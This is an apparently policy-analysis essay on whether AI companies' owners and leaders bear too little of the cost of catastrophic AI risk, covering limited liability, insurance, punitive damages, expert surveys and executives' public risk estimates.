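Altman and his co-founder Brockman replied with a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence until companies have proved that their safeguards work. They did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. They suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text. Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which would make it hard for rivals to check one another.

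Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could also break competition law, because the agreement might count as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News. By November, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) had published advice on the problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. A law that required every company to slow down would avoid this legal risk.

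The race models would predict these requests, since the companies want a rule that binds their rivals as well as themselves. But companies might ask for the same rule for other reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford compliance costs that would burden small ones. The journalist Reed Albergotti argued that a slowdown would help the companies financially, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. A company could therefore want a slowdown even if it saw no danger of disaster.

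Anthropic's own conduct fits less well with the strictest version of the theory, in which a company would not delay because it is certain its rival would win everything in the meantime. In the second essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first.

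The delay was only partial, because smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Investors did not punish Anthropic for it either, and its shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, although a broker also recommended them that day and they joined a major stock index. Six weeks may be too short for a rival to win the race, and a six-month delay with a competitor close behind would be a much harder test.

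## What the law lets companies and their owners lose

If an AI system caused $1 trillion of damage, a court could order its developer to pay the victims $1 trillion. This gives the developer a reason to be careful, but that reason stops growing once the damages exceed what the company has. A company with $50 billion loses the same $50 billion whether it owes $50 billion or $1 trillion.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, even if the company cannot pay for all the harm it caused. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 would lose $8,300 if the company went bankrupt, but the victims could not claim the buyer's house or savings. The rule lets companies raise money from millions of people who know little about how the business is run, but it also leaves victims to bear whatever loss the company cannot pay.

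### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay in full for an accident they might cause have too little reason to take care and too much reason to take up dangerous activities. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the premium would cover damages they would never have paid.

Suppose that safety work costing $2 billion would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The work would save society an average of 0.5 percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so it is worth doing. A company with only $50 billion to lose would save an average of 0.5 percent of that, or $0.25 billion, so it would decline to do the work. If the same company were worth $1 trillion, it would save $5 billion and do the work. It would break even at a value of $400 billion.

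The table gives the average saving for companies of different sizes. The last column assumes a disaster ten times as large.

| Amount at stake | Saving, $1 trillion disaster | Saving, $10 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Company with $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Company with $400 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Company with $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Company with $2 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
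| Society | $5 billion | $50 billion |

A company worth $1 trillion therefore has enough reason to prevent the smaller disaster but not the larger one. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that saved society $50 billion.

### What trillion-dollar valuations change

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that giants such as Google could easily pay, but many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion.

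Those figures are out of date. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price in November 2026, counting only issued shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares it has promised. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.77 trillion when it listed in June. OpenAI had not yet listed, though The Korea Times called it the industry's next major listing. The stake it reportedly offered the American government implies a value of about $850 billion.

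All of these companies are above $400 billion, so in the example they would pay for the safety work. This weakens the argument that limited liability makes the leading developers careless, at least for disasters of up to about $1 trillion. The argument still applies well to smaller developers.

Victims might not get paid even if a company's share price is high. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against about $895 billion in commitments to buy or lease, nearly all of it for computing. The share sale and a private placement raised another $107 billion, although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said that some of the shares on offer belonged to existing holders, who would keep the proceeds. In a bankruptcy, victims would compete with other creditors, which could include Google and Amazon. Anthropic has agreed to buy $111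 billion of cloud computing from Google and $110 billion from Amazon, even if it doesn't use it all, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quoted.

But the owners would lose their $1.1 trillion even if the victims collected only a tenth of it. **A high valuation can therefore make a company more careful without making it able to compensate the people it harms.**

Valuations are also volatile. On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares reached $114.99, then fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That fall erased more than $250 billion in market value. A long slump in AI shares could push a company's valuation below $400 billion just when it was short of money for safety.

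A more basic difficulty is that some safety work takes time as well as money. Investors value these companies highly because they expect them to release more powerful systems soon. If the safety work in the example delayed a release and lowered the company's value by 1 percent, a $1 trillion company would lose $10 billion to save $5 billion. A larger company would be no more willing to wait, because its loss from the delay would grow with its value. Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

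A large company can also limit what it can lose by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary. Limited liability protects a parent company like any other shareholder, so victims might be able to claim only what the subsidiary owns. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that small firms multiplied in American industries with hazards that take years to cause harm, and concluded that companies were using small firms to avoid lawsuits. There is no comparable evidence about AI developers.

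### Why shares in a risky company resemble an option

Owning shares is similar to holding an option, a contract whose holder gains if a price rises but loses only the cost of the contract if it falls. Shareholders keep whatever is left after the company has paid its debts, and never have to cover a shortfall.

Suppose that a careful release would leave a company worth 100, while a hasty release would leave it worth 150 but carry a 20 percent chance of causing harm of 300. The owners would prefer the hasty release because they would receive 150 if no harm occurred and nothing if it did, for an average of 120. If the harm occurred, the victims would receive the company's entire 150 and still be 150 short. Including that shortfall reduces the average value of the hasty release to 90. If the harm were 3,000 instead of 300, the owners' average would still be 120.

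Lenders often restrain this kind of gamble by charging a risky company more interest, because they share in the losses but not in the extra profit. But as thezvi pointed out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so a lender gains nothing by charging more for that risk and is unlikely to do so.

### How the owners differ

Someone who owns 1 percent of a company and nothing else would agree with the company's calculation of how much to spend on safety, because they bear 1 percent of both the spending and the loss. Owners disagree when they have other investments or can sell at different times.

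Anthropic's founders have most of their wealth in the company, and they cannot sell their shares for up to 365 days after the listing. Once they sell, limited liability will protect the proceeds from claims against the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so any further gain or loss will mostly affect charities.

Staff often hold unvested shares, which they forfeit if they leave before a set date. These shares give staff a financial stake in the company's survival, but they also make it expensive to resign in protest. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares outright and has another $3 million that have not vested. If she resigned over a safety problem, she would certainly lose the $3 million. Even if her resignation cut the chance of a ruinous accident by one percentage point, it would add only about $20,000 to the expected value of the shares she kept.

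Venture investors spread their money over many start-ups and expect most to fail. One company that grows a hundredfold can cover the losses on all the others, so investors have reason to favour large gambles. The people who manage venture funds typically keep about a fifth of the profits and do not have to repay investors for losses, so their pay works like an option on the fund's profits.

A diversified fund has the strongest financial reason to want safety, because it also owns the companies that a disaster would damage. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of every listed company, including an AI developer worth $50 billion, and $400 billion of the $1 trillion loss would fall on the other companies. The fund's share of the cost of the safety work is $100 million. The work saves the fund about $112 million on average, and only $12.5 million of that comes from its stake in the developer. The fund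 would therefore want the work done, even though the developer would decline to do it based on its own costs and savings alone.

The fund would still not count harm to people who own no shares, and it may be unable to make the company act. At Anthropic, the founders' special share outvotes every fund.

### What happened to bankers' fortunes in 2008

Two studies of the 2008 financial crisis seem to disagree about whether executives who take large risks suffer for them. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann examined Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. They found that each bank's five most senior executives finished the period from 2000 to 2008 well ahead, despite large losses at the end and newspaper reports that the collapse had wiped out their fortunes. The executives had taken out about $1.4 billion at Bear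 Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman through bonuses and share sales, more than their shares had been worth in 2000.

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), René Stulz and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach studied the chief executives of nearly a hundred large American banks. The executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and lost an average of about $30 million each, though the median loss was a little over $5 million. Banks whose chief executives had more to gain or lose from the share price did no better than the others, and by some measures did worse.

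Both findings can be true, because executives can keep most of their shares, lose heavily in a crash and still be rich from the shares they sold before it. Bebchuk and colleagues showed that pay gave executives a reason to take risks, but they did not show that it caused the risk-taking. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results suggest that many bankers did not see the crisis coming, because someone who expected it would have sold their shares.

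*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, gives better evidence for the argument's third premise, that a difference in exposure affects what decision-makers do. It studies banks in New England in the 1860s and 1870s. New marriage laws had put a wife's property beyond the reach of her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital and lost more in the depression that began in 1873.

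Anthropic's founders are currently more like the bankers who still held their shares in 2007 than those who had been cashing out for years. A rule that made the founders hold their shares for several years after each major release would keep more of their money at stake, but Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results are a reason not to expect too much from it. The New England study is about ordinary lending, where managers could learn from past losses, whereas no AI founder has had an AI catastrophe to learn from. Neither study of the 2008 crisis fits OpenAI's Altman, because he has no direct stake in the company.

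### Strict liability

Victims ordinarily have to prove that a company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they have to prove only that its product or activity caused the harm. That helps victims when outsiders cannot tell which precautions a developer skipped. It also gives developers a reason to reconsider activities that are dangerous even when done carefully.

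Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, and in one respect it makes the problem worse than negligence would. The figures in the example assume strict liability. Under negligence, a company that did the $2 billion of safety work would owe nothing if a disaster happened anyway. The work would cut its expected bill from 1 percent of its value to zero, instead of to 0.5 percent, so the company would do it once it had $200 billion to lose rather than $400 billion. Shavell found the same advantage in his general model. But the advantage depends on a court knowing that reasonable care included this particular safety work, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

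Both rules fail if nobody can trace the harm. If victims of the $1 trillion disaster had only a one-in-four chance of proving which system caused it, the safety work would save even a trillion-dollar company just $1.25 billion on average. The company would not do the work unless the chance of proof were at least 40 percent. Courts could in theory multiply the damages by four to make up for cases that victims cannot prove, but the company could not pay $4 trillion.

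In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect harm to become harder to trace to its source. In their model, AI makes work cheap to produce, but people still need time to check it, so firms find it profitable to use AI systems that nobody has adequately verified. The firms keep the gains, while hidden errors build up across the economy. Checking AI with more AI may not help if both make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues call for liability rules that make firms pay for rare, extreme harms. But if an error arose from many systems acting on one another's output, a court might be unable to determine whose error it was. Trout doubts that developers would be liable for many harms of this kind under current law.

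### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make companies pay for risking disasters too large to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for that risk.

The extra damages would equal the harm a catastrophe would cause, multiplied by the catastrophe's probability divided by that of the near miss. Suppose a system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of a near miss, a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. The catastrophe is a hundredth as likely as the near miss, so the company would pay an extra $100 billion if the near miss happened. On average it would pay an extra $10 billion, which equals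 the expected harm from the catastrophe (0.1 percent of $10 trillion).

This is the only one of these lawsuits that could make a company pay for extinction risk, because the court would rule before any extinction. But the damages rise quickly with the risk. At the American figure of $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. If the chance of extinction were one in a million and the near miss again had a 10 percent chance, the damages would be $800 billion, which a few companies might just be able to pay. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, the damages would be $800 trillion.

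The method also works only if near misses are visible and much more common than disasters. A company would have a strong motive to hide a small accident that could cost it $100 billion, and some catastrophes might come without warning. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A near miss that did $100 million of harm would therefore normally allow less than $1 billion in punitive damages. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, and experts disagree enormously about those probabilities.

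### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a company pay for the risk of a disaster in advance. If the insurer charges careful companies less, a company saves money by being careful, even if it could never pay for the disaster itself. The government would have to make insurance compulsory, since a company that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that when Texas required oil and gas companies to have financial cover for environmental damage, small producers did less harm and some of the worst ones left the business.

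Trout proposes compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers that covers only catastrophes. Existing policies probably pay for most everyday AI errors, but they almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure and warlike acts. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which the developers would own together. Each developer would then lose money when another had an accident, and so would have a reason to insist on inspections. He would not let a developer insure itself through a company it owns alone. Trout works for a company that insures AI and could benefit from such a law, though it did not fund the research.

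The main difficulty is that the cover is too small. With $20 billion of cover, the safety work in the example would cost $2 billion but reduce the fair premium by only $100 million, from $200 million to $100 million, so the saving would not justify the work. The insurer would not insist on it either, because it would save only the same $100 million. Trout concludes that $20 billion is too little to change much at the largest companies, and doubts that having to keep even $80 billion in reserve would make Altman or Musk act very differently. He thinks insurers could help more by paying for safety research that every developer can use and by correcting founders' overconfidence.

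According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, Anthropic shares the concern about scale and told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. It added that the market for AI insurance is young and that the company might not find cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have legal reasons to mention every conceivable risk before selling shares, so this warning does not show that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is likely. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common.

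No insurer would pay a claim for human extinction, so none has a reason to charge for the risk. Trout suggests that a government could charge for it instead, as the insurer of last resort. Since nobody would expect a payout, the premium would in effect be a Pigouvian tax, and the government could spend the money on safety.

### The nuclear precedent

Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the United States has capped what nuclear power companies pay for an accident. Each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute, which brings the total available to around $16 billion. Victims have no automatic right to anything above the cap, and Congress would decide what else to do for them.

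A similar cap for AI could be a serious mistake. If a developer's liability were capped at $16 billion, the safety work in the example would reduce its expected liability by only $80 million. A trillion-dollar company that would pay for the work without a cap would then decline to, unless it expected the disaster to destroy its business anyway.

Japan had no cap on nuclear operators' liability when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011. The operator, Tepco, could not pay the damages it owed, so the government had to rescue it. Removing a cap therefore increases what a company can lose only up to what the company is worth.

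Two other features of the American system may be more useful for AI than the cap. First, victims do not have to work out which of a plant's suppliers was at fault, because the plant's insurance pays their claims no matter who caused the accident. A similar rule for AI would help when several companies built parts of one system, but not when nobody can tell which system did the damage. Second, reactor owners have a reason to watch one another, because they all pay if one of them has an accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects every American plant. AI developers may have a similar interest. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

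### Personal and criminal liability

Limited liability protects people only as owners, so an executive can still be criminally charged or sued for his own wrongdoing. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that prosecuting AI executives would be simpler than regulating them, and compares releasing a system without safeguards to drunk driving. Its author expects little from the federal government and would rely partly on state prosecutors.

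Prison would be a loss even to an executive who owns no shares, and his company could not bear it for him. The founder with 10 to gain and 10 to lose has an acceptable-risk threshold of 50 percent. If prison would cost him another 10 and he had an even chance of conviction after a disaster, his expected loss from a disaster would rise to 15 and his threshold would fall to 40 percent. If conviction were certain, his threshold would be 33 percent.

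Conviction would be far from certain, because prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person broke the law, when hundreds of people may have worked on the system. Almost no senior American bankers went to prison over the 2008 crisis. The threat of prison could also make executives avoid putting warnings about danger in writing, which would leave everyone less informed. The threat would do nothing about extinction, but for lesser harms it would not weaken even if the damage far exceeded what any insurer could pay, because a prison sentence does not depend on the company's assets.

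The economist Dean Baker argues in The National Memo's *The Big Whine* that existing law is already a strong deterrent, because almost any AI disaster short of extinction would bankrupt the company responsible. He may be right about the bankruptcy, but once a company expects to go bankrupt, the law gives it no further reason to prevent a disaster from becoming ten times worse.

### Bills to extend or limit liability

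Baker also suspects that AI leaders warn of catastrophe partly because they want the government to protect them from lawsuits. He offers no direct evidence of this, but members of Congress have proposed changing developers' liability. One bill from 2025 would increase it and another would reduce it, and both were still pending in 2026.

The AI LEAD Act, sponsored by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. This would make it easier to sue when, for example, a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself. But victims would still have to show which product hurt them, and they could collect only what the developer was able to pay.

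The RISE Act, introduced by the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it fails. A doctor who relied on bad AI advice would remain responsible to the patient. This arrangement may be reasonable for everyday mistakes, because doctors carry malpractice insurance and can check the advice. But the Act would also reduce what a developer loses from errors that it may be better able to prevent than the doctor.

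## Different beliefs as a rival explanation

The argument's third premise is that unequal exposure affects what decision-makers do, but they might instead go ahead with AI development because they think AI is safer, or more beneficial, than the public does. Tougher liability laws would hardly affect a founder who was sure that no disaster would happen, even though the laws would give that founder more to lose from one.

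Two founders might each release a system that the public considers 20 percent likely to fail, but for different reasons. The first, a gambler, agrees with that estimate but has so much to gain that he would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The second, an optimist, has the same stakes as an unprotected citizen and would accept only 9 percent, but he thinks the risk is 2 percent. Proof that the risk was 20 percent would stop the optimist but not the gambler, who already believes it. The gambler would stop if he had a citizen's stakes, which the optimist already has.

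Nobody can run that experiment on real founders, but researchers can compare people who have similar knowledge of AI and different amounts to gain from it. Leaders who say publicly that the risk is large and carry on are also informative, because optimism about safety cannot explain what they do.

### What experts and the public expect

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares survey answers from 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, collected between August and October 2024. The adults came from a random sample of home addresses. The experts had spoken or published at one of 21 AI conferences. Pew Research Center (2025), which ran the survey, also split some of the experts' answers by employer.

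| Answer | Public | All experts | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% | 55% | 63% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% | 75% | 80% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% | 45% | 54% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% | 60% | 39% |

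The public was also more pessimistic about jobs overall, with 64 percent expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of experts. But experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers.

University researchers were 38 points more likely than the public to expect AI to be good for the country, and only 8 points less likely than company experts, which suggests that working for a company is not the main source of optimism. With only about 210 company experts in the sample, the 8-point gap is close to what chance could produce. Employer mattered much more for trust in companies, where the two groups of experts differed by 21 points. Company staff may know more about their employers' precautions, or they may prefer to think well of the companies that pay them.

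But university experts have something to gain too. Three-quarters of them expected AI to benefit them personally, and 40 percent of all the experts were students, many of whom presumably hoped for a job in the field. People who like a technology are also more likely to make a career of it. The survey therefore can't show how much of the experts' optimism comes from knowledge.

It is an even weaker guide to what executives believe. Two-thirds of the experts worked at universities, and those at companies did not necessarily work for a frontier developer, let alone run one. An executive at OpenAI or Google sees internal test results that a conference speaker does not, and usually has far more at stake.

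### Experts expect more benefit and more harm

A newer survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), found less enthusiasm in both groups but a similar gap between them. A third of AI practitioners and a tenth of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. Stanford's 2026 AI Index also reported a gap between experts and the public, but that finding is not new evidence because it relied on Pew's 2024 data, as Rossi points out in *When experts and the public see AI differently* (2026).

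Experts are more pessimistic than the public about AI disasters. In May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert said 62 percent and the public said 35 percent. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, said 70 percent.

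So experts seem to expect both larger benefits and larger accidents than the public does, and they do not generally think that AI is safer. A belief in larger benefits can be enough to change a decision. A citizen who expects to gain 1 if a project succeeds and lose 10 if it fails accepts a risk of failure of up to 9 percent. If the same citizen came to expect a gain of 3, the threshold would rise to 23 percent, and they would approve a project with a 20 percent risk of failure.

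*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated the risks of 24 kinds of harm from AI. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more if companies and governments carried on as before. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The highest estimate, 21.5 percent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons. It fell to 12 percent if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

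The panel rated the public and AI users as the most vulnerable to these risks, and governments and general-purpose AI developers as the most responsible for reducing them. It rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly because of lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. These ratings support the second premise, that decision-makers bear little of the loss, but they are outsiders' judgments about companies, not measurements of any executive's exposure.

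The panel was probably more worried than AI researchers in general. Its members specialised in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and each rated only the harms they knew about. They came from universities, governments and civil society as well as industry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because reading the research makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read it.

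### How stakes can shape beliefs

Having something to gain can change what someone believes, so the gambler and the optimist can be the same person. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave 94 pairs of students the file of a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was seeking $100,000 from a driver. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over a settlement for real money. If they failed to agree, they got the result a real judge had chosen after reading the same file. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award and could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

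Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the file. In these pairs, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers' on average, and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. The other pairs learned their roles after reading. Their guesses differed by about $6,900, and 6 percent failed to settle. Everyone read the same evidence, so the students who already knew their roles most likely interpreted it in their own favour.

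A founder is like the students who learned their roles first, because he knows what he stands to gain before he reads any safety test results. But the experiment cannot show how much this would shift his estimate. The students were playing for a few dollars, while a founder whose own life may depend on the answer has a strong reason to get it right.

Bankers before the 2008 crisis are a closer comparison. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong examined the home purchases of managers whose firms packaged mortgages into investments. If these managers had expected a crash, they should have sold their own houses or put off buying. They did neither, and some groups bought more aggressively than lawyers and financial analysts outside the mortgage business. The managers seem to have believed that the investments they were selling were sound.

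**A founder's stakes can therefore affect his decision even if he is sincere about safety, because they may have lowered his estimate of the risk.** In that case the third premise would be true even though the founder looked like an optimist. More evidence might not correct him. In a 1997 review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein reported that telling people about the bias did not remove it, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut failed negotiations from 35 to 4 percent.

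### Who joins an AI company

Decision-makers could also be unusually optimistic without any bias, because people who think the risk is too high tend not to found or join AI companies. Suppose qualified researchers' estimates of the risk are spread evenly from 0 to 40 percent, and only those with estimates below 10 percent are willing to work at an AI company. The average estimate is then 20 percent across the field but 5 percent inside the company, so a founder who asked his staff for their honest opinions would hear a much lower estimate than the field's average.

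Real companies do not filter out worried people this thoroughly. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July call for ways to slow down together. Some people join because they are worried and think they can make AI safer from the inside. Selection may therefore favour people who believe their own participation helps, whatever they think of the overall risk.

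Asking researchers to estimate the risk before they joined a company and again a few years later would help separate selection from self-serving bias. If selection explained the optimism, their estimates would be low from the start. If bias explained it, their estimates would fall after they received their shares, and fall further than those of similar researchers who stayed at universities.

### Five honest developers and one harmful project

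Too many dangerous projects can go ahead even if developers are unbiased on average and have the same stakes as everyone else. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. The person who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the action's value.

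Suppose a project's true value to society is −1, so nobody should launch it. Five developers each estimate the value with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A developer launches if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1 and has a 15.9 percent chance of happening. The chance that none of the five makes such an error is 0.841⁵, or 42 percent, so the chance that at least one launches is 58 percent.

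The last column of the table adds unequal stakes, on the assumption that each developer would also receive a gain of 1 that nobody else shares.

| Number of developers | Chance of a launch, same stakes as the public | Chance of a launch, with a private gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 75% |
| 5 | 58% | 97% |
| 10 | 82% | 99.9% |

With five developers, honest mistakes alone produce a harmful launch 58 percent of the time, and the private gain makes one almost certain. The argument's conclusion that companies take too much risk could therefore be true even if the third premise were false. Equalising everyone's stakes would still leave the 58 percent chance of a harmful launch. Requiring three of the five developers to agree would reduce it to 3 percent, and would also block a project worth +1 only 3 percent of the time.

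It is extreme to assume that the companies' errors are independent, because AI companies read the same papers and hire from one another. If half the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the chance that at least one of the five launched would fall from 58 percent to about 41 percent. A majority vote would also offer less protection, because the companies would more often be wrong together.

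### Leaders who name a large risk and continue

Some people in charge of AI development do not sound optimistic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several of the statements below, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) recorded OpenAI's. The institute campaigns for more caution about AI, but it quotes OpenAI directly.

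| Who | When | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | The chance of human extinction within a decade is over 10% |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | September 2026 | Without better safeguards, people would permanently lose control of superintelligence, and "most people could die" |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | The risks of superintelligence are "potentially catastrophic" |
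| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | There is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Reported in September 2026, original date not given | The risk is as high as 20% |

These estimates are not directly comparable, since things could go very badly without anyone dying. But they are at least as high as those of most experts. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10 percent if AI advanced rapidly and 2 percent if it advanced slowly.

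Someone who believes in a 25 percent risk could still develop AI for everyone's sake if they thought the gain from success would be at least a third as large as the loss from failure. That is conceivable for a person who expects AI to cure most diseases. Their belief about AI's benefits, rather than its safety, would then explain the decision.

Money is a weaker explanation, at least for extinction risk. In Jones's model with γ set to 2, a selfish person as rich as these founders would refuse a 0.1 percent risk however much money was offered. Hubinger's estimate is more than a hundred times higher, so a selfish leader who agreed with him would need a motive other than money. Money may matter more for disasters that a rich person could survive, which Amodei's 25 percent presumably includes.

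Leaders may also expect a rival to build the system if they don't, or think that a rival's system would be more dangerous. In either case, they would not expect stopping to remove the 25 percent risk. Their support for a joint slowdown fits both beliefs, since a joint slowdown would hold back their rivals too. Extra spending on safety would be better evidence than this support that they think their own company is the safer one. Hubinger admits that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which makes it harder to be confident that the company's participation lowers the risk.

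### Whether the warnings are marketing

The leaders might also not believe the estimates they state. GZERO Media, a news outlet, argued in September 2026 that AI leaders exaggerate, some strategically and others without realising it. Warnings make their products sound powerful ahead of a possible share sale, and support calls for a slowdown while companies are struggling to finance and build data centres. Hubinger's post appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many readers thought it was a blunder or fear marketing. The warnings could also help large companies obtain rules that burden smaller rivals, as Sacks alleged of Amodei's plan.

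Some of the warnings are much older than the companies' plans to sell shares, although the timing is still suspicious. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His tone softened as his company grew. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. If the warnings were mainly a way to attract investors, we would expect him to have stressed them more as he needed more money.

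Other executives with plenty to sell have also avoided this kind of marketing. In 2016, Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Huang, whose company may have profited more from AI than any other, has repeatedly dismissed them. In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with a shared plan to frighten governments into regulating, though a company could still want some rules and not others.

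Warnings can also hurt the company. After an accident, victims' lawyers could quote them to prove that it knew about the danger. Saying publicly that there is no plan for controlling a future product is also a strange way to advertise it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI leaders' biggest private fear is that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon. This suggests that their worry is not only for show, although the evidence is weaker because the fear reached a reporter. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has no AI company to promote, puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent.

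This evidence makes it unlikely that the warnings are only marketing, but it cannot show that a leader believes any particular number he gives. If the numbers are inflated, the behaviour is less puzzling, because a leader who says 25 percent in public but privately believes 2 percent is optimistic about safety. His financial stakes may then better explain his public statements than his decisions about what to build.

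## Whether companies restrain themselves

An AI company gives up little by issuing a warning, so a warning is not enough to show whether the company would hold back. Delaying a model means losing revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual corporate structures to make those losses easier to accept, and in 2026 both faced decisions that tested their willingness to accept them. If the structures restrain the companies, or if conscience or fear of a public backlash does, the argument's fourth premise is false and the case for outside rules is much weaker.

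### Boards that can put safety first

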